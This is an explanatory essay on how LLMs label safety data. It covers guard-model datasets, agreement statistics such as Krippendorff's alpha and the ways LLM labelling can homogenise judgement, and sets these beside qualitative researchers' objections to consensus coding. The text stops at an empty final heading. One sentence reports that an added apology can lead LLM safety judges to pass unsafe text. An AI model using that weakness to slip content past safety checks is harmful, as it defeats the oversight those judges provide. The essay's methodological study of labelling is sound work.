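# LLM annotation, human disagreement and consensus coding in safety data labelling

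## Safety labels, agreement scores and what homogenisation means

A safety label is a recorded judgement about whether a text could do harm. The text may be a user's request, a chatbot's answer or a whole conversation. The label is usually a category, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and sometimes a score or a type of harm. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need very large numbers of these labels. They train models to avoid answers labelled "unsafe", build filters to block such answers, and count how many appear in tests before release.

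People, many of them crowd workers on online platforms, once assigned most safety labels. LLMs now assign a large share, and they also suggest labels that people confirm or change. Labelling by machine is cheap and spares workers from reading violent and abusive material. It also bears on an older dispute over how to treat disagreement. People who label the same text often differ, and dataset makers commonly treat the difference as noise. Some qualitative researchers object to a similar habit in their own field, where "coding" means attaching short descriptions of meaning to passages of text. They argue that researchers who make coders agree discard legitimate readings and mistake agreement for accuracy. Whether their objection applies to safety labels depends partly on how LLMs affect the variety of human judgement. Homogenisation, the usual word for a loss of that variety, covers four different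 things.

### From written policy to finished label

Labelling starts from a codebook, a set of written rules that tell labellers when each label applies. AI companies call this a policy. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba published one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models that screen text for safety. The policy has nine categories of harm, from violence to copyright violation, and three levels of severity. Content is "unsafe" if it is harmful in most settings, "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application, and "safe" otherwise.

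Rules of this kind leave much to the labeller's judgement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that a ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether someone may quote such language in order to teach. A harder case appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model. In one test, the model declined to give the injection dose a user had asked for, then gave specific details of how to make an injection safer. A drug charity might call that good advice, but Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively and flagged many such answers for their procedural detail, even where they discouraged drug use.

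When several labellers judge the same item, someone has to combine their labels into one. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) list the usual methods: a majority vote, an average, or an expert's decision. The result is called the "gold label" or "ground truth". They argue that a dataset that keeps only this label no longer shows who held which view, or why.

Developers use safety labels to train chatbots, filter text and test models. In training, labellers typically compare two answers and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. A safety classifier, or guard model, learns from labelled examples to sort new text into safe and unsafe, and screens messages between the chatbot and its users. In testing, developers report the labels as a percentage. Anthropic sent Claude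 Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reported that 94.67% of the answers gave no harmful help, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. (Both figures are for the models without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app.) Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related details. The way graders treated harm-reduction advice therefore helped decide which model looked safer.

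The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much a classifier's score can depend on where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn. The classifier has a strict setting, which counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose one, which counts them as safe. Its F1 scores, given here out of 100, combine the share of unsafe items it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On prompts from ToxicChat, a public test set, the largest version scores 68.9 when strict and 82.8 when loose. On Aegis, another public set, the strict setting does better, scoring 91.4 against 76.0 for the loose one. The classifier is the same throughout, so the two sets' makers most likely drew the line in different places. The same problem can arise over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from one card are generally not comparable with scores from the next, because policies,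 graders and datasets all change.

### Where models now do the labelling

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of LLMs as judges, describes three uses for them: building data, improving models and testing models. Safety work uses LLM judges for all three.

Anthropic trains Claude partly on feedback that Claude itself produces. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which sets out the values Claude should have and the reasons for them. Claude uses it to write training conversations and suitable answers, and to rank possible answers. Those rankings can be used in place of human preference labels. Anthropic also pays crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

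Guard models need hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and LLMs do much of the labelling. For Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team gathered more than 1.19 million samples, some with human labels. Several of the company's own general models labelled the rest by vote. On a small human-labelled set, the vote reached an F1 score above 0.9 out of 1.

The "controversial" label in that dataset marks items on which two models conflicted. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team made one model stricter and the other looser by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples in the training data. The label therefore identifies items on which a Qwen model's verdict changes with the training mix. People might disagree about quite different items, and only many human labels per item could show whether they do.

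Other teams remove contested items. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 51,000 items in 13 language settings from the text of 17 regional regulatory sources. Five LLMs from five companies read each item with the relevant rules and decided whether it broke them. The team kept an item only if at least four LLMs agreed on its label. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers pooled many public datasets, each with its own implicit standard of safety. They removed samples on which the standards conflicted, about 10% of the data.

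With synthetic data, the label can come before the text instead of after it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes another guard model, whose developers fixed a written constitution before generating any examples. The constitution defines both the harmful side of each boundary and the legitimate side, such as journalism, victim support or legal discussion. Each example generated from it already has a label before anyone reads it, so disagreement can arise only if someone checks the example afterwards.

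Automated judges are now routine in testing. OpenAI had LLM-based graders check GPT-5's answers against its policies. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took real conversations without identifying details, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and labelled those answers automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. About one answer in 2,100 would violate it, so human labellers would have to read a very large number of answers to count the violations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which Claude models grade the test answers and human review serves as an additional check. The classifiers that monitor live conversations are also Claude models, so one family of models writes, grades and screens the answers.

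### Replacement and mediation

A model can replace human annotators or mediate their judgements. In replacement, the model assigns the label and no person judges the item, so the labels can't show where people might have disagreed. In mediation, a person assigns the label after seeing the model's suggestion, which may change their decision.

Replacement and mediation can occur in the same dataset. *PlanGuard* (2026) concerns a guard model for robots and other physical agents that act on multi-step plans. Three LLMs vote on its training labels, so nearly every training item is a case of replacement. In the test set, experts mediate by reviewing every candidate label and removing the cases that are wrong or that they cannot resolve.

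To check the training labels, three experts agreed on how to apply the criteria, then independently relabelled 1% of the set without seeing the models' labels. The models' vote matched the experts' consensus on 96.0% of items. This is strong evidence that the models can reproduce a consensus answer. Because the comparison uses only the consensus, it does not show how much the experts disagreed before reaching it.

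*DT-Guard* (2026) gives people a narrower role. Its developers pooled 1.9 million samples from public safety datasets and had an LLM, GLM-5.1, relabel them. When repeated rounds of relabelling unanimously contradicted the original label, an expert reviewed the case. If the expert confirmed the correction, the sample stayed in the dataset with its new label. If the expert rejected it, the sample was removed, so the original label was not restored in either case.

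A third arrangement is a blind audit. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, has three LLMs label each question-answer pair and provisionally accepts unanimous labels. Three experts then independently label a random 20% of the unanimous cases under a blind protocol, comparing their decisions only afterwards. For the other 80%, the LLMs replace human annotators. Annotators who cannot see the models' label cannot be influenced by it, so a blind audit tests replacement without becoming mediation.

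### Majority vote, soft labels and Krippendorff's alpha

An invented example shows what the common ways of combining labels keep and lose. Ten people each label four conversations. In one, a chatbot gives instructions for a pipe bomb, and all ten call it unsafe. In another, it advises a diabetic to skip insulin, and nine call that unsafe. A joke about a religious group gets six "unsafe" votes, and an explanation of how to sharpen a kitchen knife gets one.

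| Conversation | "Unsafe" votes (of 10) | Soft label (share "unsafe") | Majority vote | Pairs of people who disagree (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 10 | 1.0 | unsafe | 0 |
| Insulin | 9 | 0.9 | unsafe | 9 |
| Joke | 6 | 0.6 | unsafe | 24 |
| Knife | 1 | 0.1 | safe | 9 |

A majority vote keeps whichever label more than half the annotators chose. It labels both the bomb and the joke unsafe, although no annotator considered the bomb safe and 40% considered the joke safe. A soft label keeps the full distribution, so the joke is recorded as 60% unsafe and 40% safe. Oesterling and colleagues describe majority voting as the typical practice in safety datasets.

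Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, measures how far independent labellers agree beyond what chance would give:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of label pairs within the same conversation that differ. Ten labels make 45 pairs, so four conversations make 180. Of these, 0 + 9 + 24 + 9 = 42 differ, and 42 ÷ 180 is 0.233. Expected disagreement is the share of differing pairs among all 40 labels, regardless of conversation. With 26 "unsafe" and 14 "safe" labels, 26 × 14 = 364 of the 780 possible pairs differ, or 0.467. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.233 ÷ 0.467, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data that reach about 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions down to 0.667, so these labels fall below even the lower threshold.

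Suppose a model labels the same four conversations ten times and returns unsafe, unsafe, unsafe, safe on every run. Observed disagreement is zero and alpha is 1, twice the human raters' score, but the higher score adds no information about the conversations. The model's labels match the human majority, so they leave out the six of forty human judgements that differed from it: one on the insulin, four on the joke and one on the knife. A majority vote would have removed the same six.

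A model that reversed these labels, calling the bomb safe and the knife unsafe on every run, would also score 1. Alpha measures consistency, which Chehbouni and colleagues call reliability, following measurement theory in the social sciences. They distinguish it from validity, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Random errors lower reliability, but systematic errors can ruin validity without changing reliability. The reflexive researchers' objection to agreement scores also starts from this difference between reliability and validity.

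Alpha also depends on the mix of items. If we replace the knife item with a second conversation that nine people call unsafe, the number of disagreeing pairs is still 42. But there are now 34 "unsafe" labels and 6 "safe" ones, so expected disagreement drops to 0.262 and alpha falls from 0.5 to 0.11. Alpha can therefore differ between two datasets because of their items alone.

Simple percentages of agreement between people and models also need care. In the example, the model matches 34 of the 40 human labels, or 85%, and no one has made an obvious mistake. Zhao and colleagues report a similar number. They recruited ten people per item to label samples from each language, and on average the human labels agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time. One would expect a figure of that size if the models gave good majority labels and people differed in ordinary ways, or if people all agreed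 and the model was wrong on nearly a fifth of the items. One could distinguish these cases by looking at the ten labels on each item, but not from the average alone.

### Four meanings of homogenisation

The claim that LLM labelling homogenises judgement may mean that labels on each item vary less, that different groups of people label more alike, that everyone's labels move towards the model's, or that separate datasets repeat the same mistakes. Each of these needs its own measurement, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

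The loss in the worked example is the lower spread of labels. One way to measure it is to compare each item's share of disagreeing pairs before and after the model is introduced. For the joke, the share falls from 24 in 45, or 53%, to zero. Entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a distribution is, also works. Before the model is introduced, the joke scores 0.97 bits out of a possible 1, the insulin and the knife 0.47 each, and the bomb 0. Alpha is a poor substitute for either measure because it depends on the mix of items.

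Disagreement can remain when models replace human annotators. Oesterling and colleagues had five LLMs from two families label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and found that every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items. These were older and mostly small models, but newer work has found the same kind of disagreement. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and text, uses three guard models that frequently reach different decisions on the same request or answer. It therefore replaces the binary majority vote with a five-level label. Disagreement among models still differs from disagreement among people. For example, two guard models may disagree about an oddly worded request that every human reader finds harmless, and agree about a joke that divides human readers.

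Differences between groups can disappear while the spread of votes on each item stays the same. Suppose that five of the ten people belong to the religious group in the joke. The six "unsafe" votes could come from five members and one other person, or from three people in each group. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases, but the gap between the groups is 80 percentage points in the first and zero in the second. A model that reproduced the soft label perfectly could therefore still fail to show that the people targeted by the joke object to it and most others do not. The spread can also shrink without narrowing the gap, although complete agreement removes both. If members move from four "unsafe" votes to five and the others from two to three, disagreeing pairs fall from 24 to 16 while the gap stays at 40 points.

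The measurement requires labels that researchers can sort by group, with enough labels in each group. Oesterling and colleagues used DICES, a public set of 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled for safety by 123 people. They grouped the annotators by age, gender, education and ethnicity, fitted simple rules to each group's majority labels, and compared these with rules fitted to the overall majority labels. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group labelled unsafe but the overall majority labelled safe. A model trained only on the overall majority labels cannot learn those distinctions. Researchers cannot make this comparison with a dataset that has only one label per item, whether from a person or a model.

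Mediation can shift people's labels towards the model's because they see its suggestions. Agreement alone does not prove such a shift. The ten people in the example matched the model on 85% of labels without seeing its verdicts, so only a rise above that baseline would be evidence. A clean test randomly assigns people to label with or without the suggestion and compares how often each group matches the model. A stronger test shows some people "safe" and others "unsafe" as the suggestion for the same conversation, so any difference between the groups' labels must come from the suggestion.

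Such a shift can even increase the spread. If the model wrongly suggests "unsafe" for the knife, and five of the nine people who would have said "safe" follow it, the "unsafe" votes go from one to six and the disagreeing pairs rise from 9 to 24. A researcher who looked only at spread would report more diversity, even though five people had given up their own view. Spread can also fall with no model involved, for example when a team rewrites an unclear rule.

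Errors can repeat across a collection of datasets when the models that label them share blind spots. If two models each mislabel 10% of items independently, both will be wrong on about 1%. If they share their blind spots completely, both will be wrong on the same 10%, and comparing their labels won't reveal the errors. Researchers can measure this overlap by comparing how often both models are wrong with how often they would both be wrong if their errors were independent. This requires trustworthy reference labels, which are hardest to get for items on which people legitimately differ.

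Safety datasets may share labelling errors. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which an added apology could lead safety judges to pass an unsafe text as harmless. Judges with this weakness would mislabel the same kind of item in every dataset they label. The datasets also have sources in common, which makes shared errors more likely but does not show how frequent they are. A table of guard models in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists HH-RLHF, a collection of human preference labels from Anthropic, among the training data of both Meta's LlamaGuard-2 and Google's ShieldGemma. Qwen3Guard learned partly from the votes of other Qwen models, and it is now one of the three judges that label requests and answers for *SafeAtlas-VL*. A mistake in the original Qwen models could pass into Qwen3Guard and then into the *SafeAtlas-VL* labels.

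Direct measurements of shared error are scarcer. In *PlanGuard*, the vote of three models reached an F1 of 95.65% against the experts' consensus, while the individual models scored between 89.89% and 91.67%. This gain would have been impossible if all three always erred on the same items, so their mistakes overlap only in part. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) tests for "excessive homogeneity" among three labelling models, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, by comparing their votes pair by pair on a sample of 500 items where they had split two to one. It concludes from the moderate similarity that the models had diverse perspectives. However, exactly one of the three pairs agrees in any two-to-one split, so average pairwise agreement in this sample had to be one third, whatever the models were like. The sample also excluded the items that matter most for shared error, those on which all three models agreed and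 were wrong.

Datasets can share an error even when they show every other sign of variety. A model could return a range of labels for each item and preserve the differences between groups, without anyone seeing its suggestions, and still misread the same slang term in ten datasets. Ten datasets with a single machine label per item have no spread of labels within items, but if unrelated models produced them, their mistakes may differ, and comparing the datasets would expose many of them.

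## Why reflexive researchers object to consensus coding

Thematic analysis is a common way of studying interviews and other text. Researchers code the text and develop broader patterns called themes. In 2006 the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published a guide to the method that researchers still cite. Their paper *One size fits all?* lists practices that other authors wrongly say Braun and Clarke recommend, including codebooks, consensus coding and agreement scores. They object to all three in their own kind of research, which they now call reflexive thematic analysis. In 2025 they also joined an open letter against using generative AI for it.

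Braun and Clarke open their article with a reviewer who asked how they had tried to avoid bias in one of their studies. They thought the request was mistaken because, in their view, no unbiased reading exists, though many researchers would regard such a request as ordinary quality control.

### Three kinds of thematic analysis

Part of the dispute arises because different approaches share the name "thematic analysis". Braun and Clarke, in *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, divide them into coding reliability, codebook and reflexive approaches.

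Researchers who use a coding reliability approach settle their themes early, often from the interview questions. They write a codebook that gives each code a label, a definition, instructions for recognising it and some examples. Several coders then apply the codebook independently, the team calculates how far they agree, and the coders usually resolve their differences by consensus. Some advocates prefer coders who don't know the research question, so that it can't influence their coding. Safety policies such as Qwen3Guard's are codebooks of this kind.

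Codebook approaches also start from a written list of codes, but mostly for practical reasons. A team may need to divide the interviews among its members, include people with no research training, or meet a funder's deadline. Researchers at Britain's National Centre for Social Research developed one version, framework analysis, in the 1980s for policy studies. Teams that use codebook approaches don't usually measure agreement between coders.

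Reflexive researchers don't use a codebook. They read the material repeatedly, expand, split or merge their codes as the interpretation develops, and only then produce themes. A codebook written in advance would fix the codes too soon, and Braun and Clarke see little point in writing one afterwards, because another reading could change the codes again.

Braun and Clarke explain the difference between these approaches using a distinction that Louise Kidder and Michelle Fine drew in 1987. "Small q" research uses qualitative data, such as interviews, but keeps the quantitative values of objectivity, replication and control of the researcher's influence. "Big Q" research also uses qualitative data, but treats knowledge as dependent on who produces it and where. Coding reliability is small q, the reflexive approach is Big Q, and codebook approaches fall in between. Braun and Clarke's colleague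 Nikki Hayfield coined "confused q" for studies that mix the two sets of values without noticing. Braun and Clarke admit that the inventors of the other approaches might not recognise themselves in this scheme.

The approaches also differ over what a theme is. In coding reliability work, a theme is often a summary of a topic. *One size fits all?* gives the example of a study of patients with multiple sclerosis, in which the two themes were what helped and what hindered talking about stress with a doctor. Answers under each theme were about the same subject but could differ in meaning. In reflexive work, a theme is a claim about meaning, such as "weight-loss activity as good for every woman" in a study of attitudes to weight loss.

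### One passage coded twice

An invented interview shows the difference. A researcher is studying what stops new mothers from getting help with depression, and one mother says:

> The health visitor asked how I was feeling and I said fine. My mum had five of us and never once sat down. And you hear about people having their kids taken off them. So she ticked her box and went. I was quite proud of myself, to be honest.

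In the coding reliability version, the team uses a codebook with four codes: family expectations, fear of child protection, service failings and practical obstacles. Coders A and B apply it separately to the same five segments and then meet. The last column shows how a reflexive researcher, working alone, codes the passage.

| Segment | Coder A | Coder B | Agreed code | Reflexive researcher's code |
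|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said she was fine | none | none | none | "Fine" as the right answer in a test |
| Her mother never sat down | family expectations | family expectations | family expectations | Measuring herself against her mother |
| Children taken away | fear of child protection | fear of child protection | fear of child protection | Being watched as a parent |
| Visitor ticked the box and left | service failings | none | service failings | Both got what they wanted from the visit |
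| Proud of herself | none | none | none | Hiding it well as an achievement |

The coders agree on four of the five segments before their meeting and on all five after it. B had left the fourth uncoded because the mother seemed to want the visitor gone, so the visitor's leaving was hardly a failing. B gave way, and the agreed column does not record B's objection. The remark about pride is lost too, though the coders never disagreed about it, because no code covers it.

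The reflexive researcher might build a theme from the first, fourth and fifth segments, such as "a good mother passes inspection". A researcher who had worked as a health visitor might instead read the fourth segment as a sign of how little time the job allows. Braun and Clarke would expect each researcher to explain how they arrived at their reading, but would not require them to agree on one.

The coding reliability version is still useful. If the team codes 60 interviews this way, it can report how many mothers mention child protection, which could help a health service decide what its leaflets should say. The reflexive analysis can't provide that number, though it might explain why better leaflets would not persuade this mother to speak.

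### Subjectivity as a resource

Braun and Clarke mainly argue that the researcher's own standpoint helps with interpretation. They describe subjectivity as the primary tool of reflexive analysis and reject the term "researcher bias" because it implies that unbiased knowledge is possible. One of their examples is a study of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong. The researcher, Ho, thought about having employed such workers and having once been a junior nurse, and imagined being in the situations they described. Ho then searched the interviews for similar or contrary experiences. A coder chosen for knowing nothing about the subject could not have drawn on such experience.

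Reflexive analysis doesn't need several coders. Braun and Clarke say that a single coder is typical, and that collaboration can also produce good coding if its aim is deeper interpretation rather than consensus. In the Social Research Association's *Thematic analysis*, they write that fixed codebooks, multiple independent coders and agreed themes "simply don't make sense" once researchers see subjectivity as a resource.

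A reflexive researcher working alone produces one reading, and two coders who keep both their codings may preserve more variety, so reflexive researchers who object to consensus coding are not asking for more perspectives. Their objection combines four arguments. Braun and Clarke make the first, third and fourth, while the second comes mostly from people who code in teams.

### Argument 1: no single correct coding exists for agreement to approximate

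Agreement between coders is a sign of accuracy only if there is a correct way to code the data. Braun and Clarke deny that there is, because a set of interviews does not "hold" a single analysis and researchers create themes instead of discovering them. In the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, they conclude that the logic behind agreement scores disappears without one accurate way to code data.

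Reflexive researchers argue that many true and useful things can be said about one interview, and that no procedure will pick out the right set. They still consider some analyses rich and insightful and others thin and unconvincing, though they think none can be correct. They also don't have to deny that an external reality exists, and those who study people's experiences usually assume that those experiences are real.

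In *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research*, the psychologist Lakens (2026) finds such arguments unconvincing. He thinks reliability matters in qualitative work for the same reasons as elsewhere, and quotes Seale and Silverman's warning that giving it up can lead to "methodological anarchy", in which all claims count equally. The warning doesn't apply to Braun and Clarke, who do judge some analyses to be better than others. But their standards are harder to apply than an agreement score. Two readers may disagree about whether an analysis is insightful, and neither can prove the other wrong by repeating the analysis.

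Klaus Krippendorff, whose alpha the first section explained, offers a defence that does not depend on a single correct coding. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) quote two of his definitions in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*. The first calls a procedure reliable if it responds to the same thing in the same way whatever the circumstances. The second defines reliability as the degree to which members of a particular community agree on how they read a text. On this view, a high score shows that a reading is shared and repeatable within a community, which is worth knowing even if other communities read the text differently. Argument 1 refutes the stronger claim that the score shows the reading to be correct.

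Armstrong and colleagues (1997), in *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, noted that no empirical qualitative study had formally examined how much researchers agree when nobody makes them. They asked six researchers to identify themes in the same focus-group transcript. The six agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

Both sides can cite this result. Defenders of reliability can argue that six people who had not negotiated with one another found much the same things, so the transcript must have limited what they could reasonably find. Lakens reads the study this way. He thinks the researchers differed mainly in how much detail they gave, and that clearer instructions would have removed most of the difference. By his account, Armstrong and colleagues took the differences to show how subjective qualitative research is.

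Braun and Clarke's distinction between topics and meanings suggests why one result can support two conclusions. Almost any reader of the invented interview would notice the mother's family and her fear of losing her children, but readers would differ over whether the passage is about a failing service or the effort she puts into seeming well. If "packaging" means choices like these, the six researchers agreed on the part that reflexive researchers find least interesting. If it means only that some wrote longer summaries than others, Lakens is right. A study of one transcript can't show which kind of difference is more common, but it counts against the extreme view that analysts' themes share little.

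Lakens describes a newer comparison, a 2025 study by Makel and colleagues in which two teams separately analysed education researchers' written answers about questionable and open research practices. The teams used different analytic approaches and reported generally similar themes. Makel and colleagues concluded that independent teams "with similar positionality", meaning similar social and professional standpoints, can reach much the same result. This conclusion does little to challenge Braun and Clarke's position, since they would expect people with similar standpoints to notice similar things. Having teams with different backgrounds analyse the same answers would be a stronger test.

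### Argument 2: reconciling coders discards readings that carry information

McDonald and colleagues, who study how people use computers, distinguish reliability from agreement, which researchers often confuse. Coders show reliability when they independently give the same code to the same text. They reach agreement, as McDonald and colleagues use the term, when they reconcile their differences through discussion. Even coders who choose the same code may understand it differently, and the article says those differences "may be valuable". It warns that trying to be reliable might make researchers less sensitive to nuance, and that rigid demands for reliability can marginalise some perspectives.

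McDonald and colleagues also describe cases in which agreement can do harm. Feminist researchers, for example, may want to challenge the categories that powerful groups use to describe everyone else, but a team that has to agree on its codes may fall back on those categories. McDonald and colleagues draw this argument from other scholars' writing on method and don't test it experimentally.

Janice Morse, a methodologist, makes a related point more harshly. *Spotlight on Qualitative Methods*, a guide from the population health research association IAPHS, quotes her as saying that using a second coder keeps an analysis "superficial, obvious, insignificant and trite". The guide explains that people can apply less nuanced codes more consistently. Braun and Clarke make the same complaint about codebooks. The nuance is lost before any coder gives way to another, because a team that expects to be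 measured on agreement has a reason to write "family expectations" and leave out "hiding it well as an achievement".

Other interpretations are lost in the consensus meeting. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, gives examples from his own health studies. In one, coders from several disciplines had to reach consensus on interviews about recruiting pregnant people through online patient portals. They often gave way on one passage to win support on another, and the team rarely recorded these trades. In a second study, a senior researcher and a medical illustrator worked together to code interviews with cancer patients. The illustrator often deferred, and the codes tended to follow the senior researcher's interpretation.

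A third project suggests that such teams could lose useful differences in interpretation. Halpin and two colleagues studied how patients awaiting stem cell transplants reacted to educational videos. Team members with a clinical perspective and those who studied conversation had different ideas of what counted as confusion, and Halpin calls these differences productive. His only evidence is his own recollections, and he doesn't report how many codes changed or whether the findings would have differed. His account does show that consensus can come from rank or bargaining, and that someone who sees only the agreed codes can't tell whether it did.

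Defenders reply that checking agreement often reveals the different readings. Halpin cites O'Connor and Joffe's 2020 guide to intercoder reliability for the view that using several coders deepens an analysis by prompting debate. Without the comparison, coder B in the invented example would not have had to explain why the visitor's departure was not a failing. McDonald and colleagues likewise recommend looking for points of disagreement whether or not the team resolves them, and suggest that authors consider publishing the passages that coders disagreed on.

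Some disagreements should also be resolved. Lakens summarises the advice of Kathleen MacQueen and colleagues, based on long experience at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Coders work on the same text independently, compare results and rewrite unclear definitions until they can apply the codes consistently. MacQueen and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that a code is ambiguous. If A counts every short visit as a service failing and B counts only visits that the mother wanted to be longer, they may see the mother in the same way and only need a better definition.

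In an exercise by Campbell and colleagues, which Lakens also describes, coders applied a detailed codebook to long interviews and agreed 54% of the time on average. Part of the difficulty was deciding where a relevant passage began and ended, a problem the invented example avoids by giving both coders the same segments. After discussion, the coders had resolved 91% of their disagreements and agreed 96% of the time. This increase of about 42 percentage points might have come from coders correcting misread definitions, changing their minds or giving in, and the percentages don't show how much each contributed.

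Argument 2 is therefore most convincing for disagreements that remain once the definitions are clear. It also depends on the team discarding the separate codings. If the team keeps them and records the reasons for each change, it can reach consensus and still show what the consensus left out.

### Argument 3: agreement from shared training is not evidence of accuracy

In their answers for the University of Auckland, Braun and Clarke offer another explanation for high agreement scores. Two coders may agree because they were trained to code the same way. This argument would hold even if a correct coding existed, since both coders could have learned the same mistake.

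McDonald and colleagues' own study shows how training and agreement go together. To decide which conference papers to include, they first discussed their criteria. Two of them then coded 30 papers and agreed on every one. They disagreed on seven of another 70, which gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. This passed the usual threshold of 0.8, so they divided the remaining papers between them. The score was good evidence that either person could do the job, but it couldn't show that their definition of a "qualitative" paper was right, because both were applying the definition they had agreed on.

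In *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, Halpin (2024) quotes a warning from 1980 that coders might turn into "brainwashed" automatons who assign whatever codes they think the researcher wants. He also describes how coders can agree on a vague code because they share a background. In his example, coders would have to interpret the code "finite cognitive processing" from their own experience if the codebook did not define it well. Two people with similar experience might then agree for reasons that appear nowhere in the instructions.

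Halpin accepts agreement scores for some purposes, but wants a stricter test than most teams use. He thinks the statistic is appropriate when coders who had no part in writing the codebook could apply it with the same result. If the people who wrote the codebook also supply the score, it shows only that the team is consistent with itself, which he says risks "the illusion of rigor". His test is close to Krippendorff's idea of replicability. Coders have to reach agreement from the written instructions, without help from the original team's conversations.

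Defenders of consensus coding don't see it as a problem that instructions produce agreement. MacQueen and colleagues expect a good codebook to make consistent coding possible even if coders wouldn't naturally see the same themes.

Outside coders can still repeat an error in the rules. If the codebook in the example defined "service failings" to include every visit of less than ten minutes, new coders with a stopwatch would agree perfectly, but they would all miscode a short visit that suited the mother. Argument 3 limits what an agreement score can prove, but it doesn't make the score worthless. Low agreement among trained coders is a sign that the rules are unclear or the material is hard to classify. High agreement among outsiders shows that the rules are usable, though researchers still have to justify the rules themselves in some other way.

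### Argument 4: reporting agreement hides the analyst's responsibility for the interpretation

Every analysis involves choices about what to ask, which passages to quote and what they mean. Braun and Clarke argue that appeals to coding reliability can obscure the researcher's responsibility for those choices. They make the same complaint about the passive voice and about the phrase "themes emerged", which suggests that the themes appeared without anyone's help. (They have repeated this so often that an online shop sells a badge reading "Themes. Do Not. Emerge.")

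In the invented study, someone decided that the topic was barriers and wrote four codes, none of which covered pride. A report of 80% agreement before discussion would sound impersonal despite those decisions. Neither coder made them during the coding, and the percentage would be the same whoever had made them.

McDonald and colleagues examined 251 qualitative papers from two leading computing conferences between 2016 and 2018, all of which described how the data were analysed. In 130 of them, just over half, the authors did not state how many people had done the analysis, often writing only "we" or "the team". Most of these papers contained no agreement score, so scores can't be the main reason authors are vague about who interpreted the data.

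Lakens, by contrast, complains of studies about science itself whose authors clearly wanted a particular result. He says that qualitative researchers who reject reliability can easily tell the story they want, which a second, independent coder makes harder. He had set aside 8,000 euros of a 1.5-million-euro project for "red teams", outside critics who look for faults in a study before it begins, and now plans to use them for qualitative work as well. McDonald and colleagues also list protection against confirmation bias among the reasons to use several coders.

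O'Connor and Joffe, in a passage that Lakens quotes, add that a reliability check helps researchers communicate with their readers by showing that the basic structure of the analysis means something to more than one person. Readers who can't read the interviews themselves have good reason to want that assurance.

A reflexive account does not fully replace an agreement score, because a researcher may candidly describe their background and assumptions and still have ignored half the evidence. Researchers can address Braun and Clarke's complaint and keep the score by stating who wrote the codebook, who applied it and how the coders settled their differences. Argument 4 is an objection to using agreement in place of that information.

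### When agreement suits the aim

Both camps accept that the right method depends on the question. McDonald and colleagues recommend measuring reliability when several people will divide up a large dataset, when the categories are fixed in advance, or when the findings depend on counts. Halpin also recommends it for studies with direct consequences for people, such as interviews with patients that help to decide what a clinical trial should measure. McDonald and colleagues advise against it when codes are only a step towards a theory, or when the analysis draws on one researcher's years of fieldwork. They think one coder is enough for very simple decisions, and they did not calculate a score for their own search for particular terms in papers.

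Braun and Clarke similarly concede that a codebook or coding reliability approach might have suited one study better than the reflexive approach its researchers cited. The study asked people using mental health services about having their progress monitored, and the researchers had decided in advance to list the helpful and unhelpful aspects. Braun and Clarke object to reviewers who apply one approach's standards to all qualitative research.

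Researchers also seek consensus much more often than they measure agreement. Of the 251 papers that McDonald and colleagues examined, 139 described some way of reaching agreement and only 32 reported using an agreement measure. Of the 65 that named thematic analysis as their method, 36 described seeking agreement and four used a measure. Arguments 1 and 3, insofar as they are about scores, therefore apply directly to a small minority of these papers. Argument 2 applies to many more, because coders can talk one another out of a reading whether or not anyone calculates alpha.

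The 2019 article has since become a standard reference. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, analysed 919 computing publications that cite it and read some of them closely. They repeatedly found authors who committed to interpretation while also responding to expectations about coding, agreement and validation. This looks like what Hayfield called "confused q", although some of the combinations may be deliberate. The sample includes only publications that cite an article about reliability, so it can't show how common the mixture is among qualitative researchers generally.

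McDonald and Seberger criticise reflexive habits as much as agreement scores. Researchers now routinely state their identity and standpoint, but these statements too can become a formality that reveals little about how they reached their findings. McDonald and Seberger propose that researchers instead trace how their understanding developed, with humility about their interpretations. In the invented study, that would mean recording why coder B left the fourth segment blank and what changed B's mind.

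## What disagreement among safety labellers consists of

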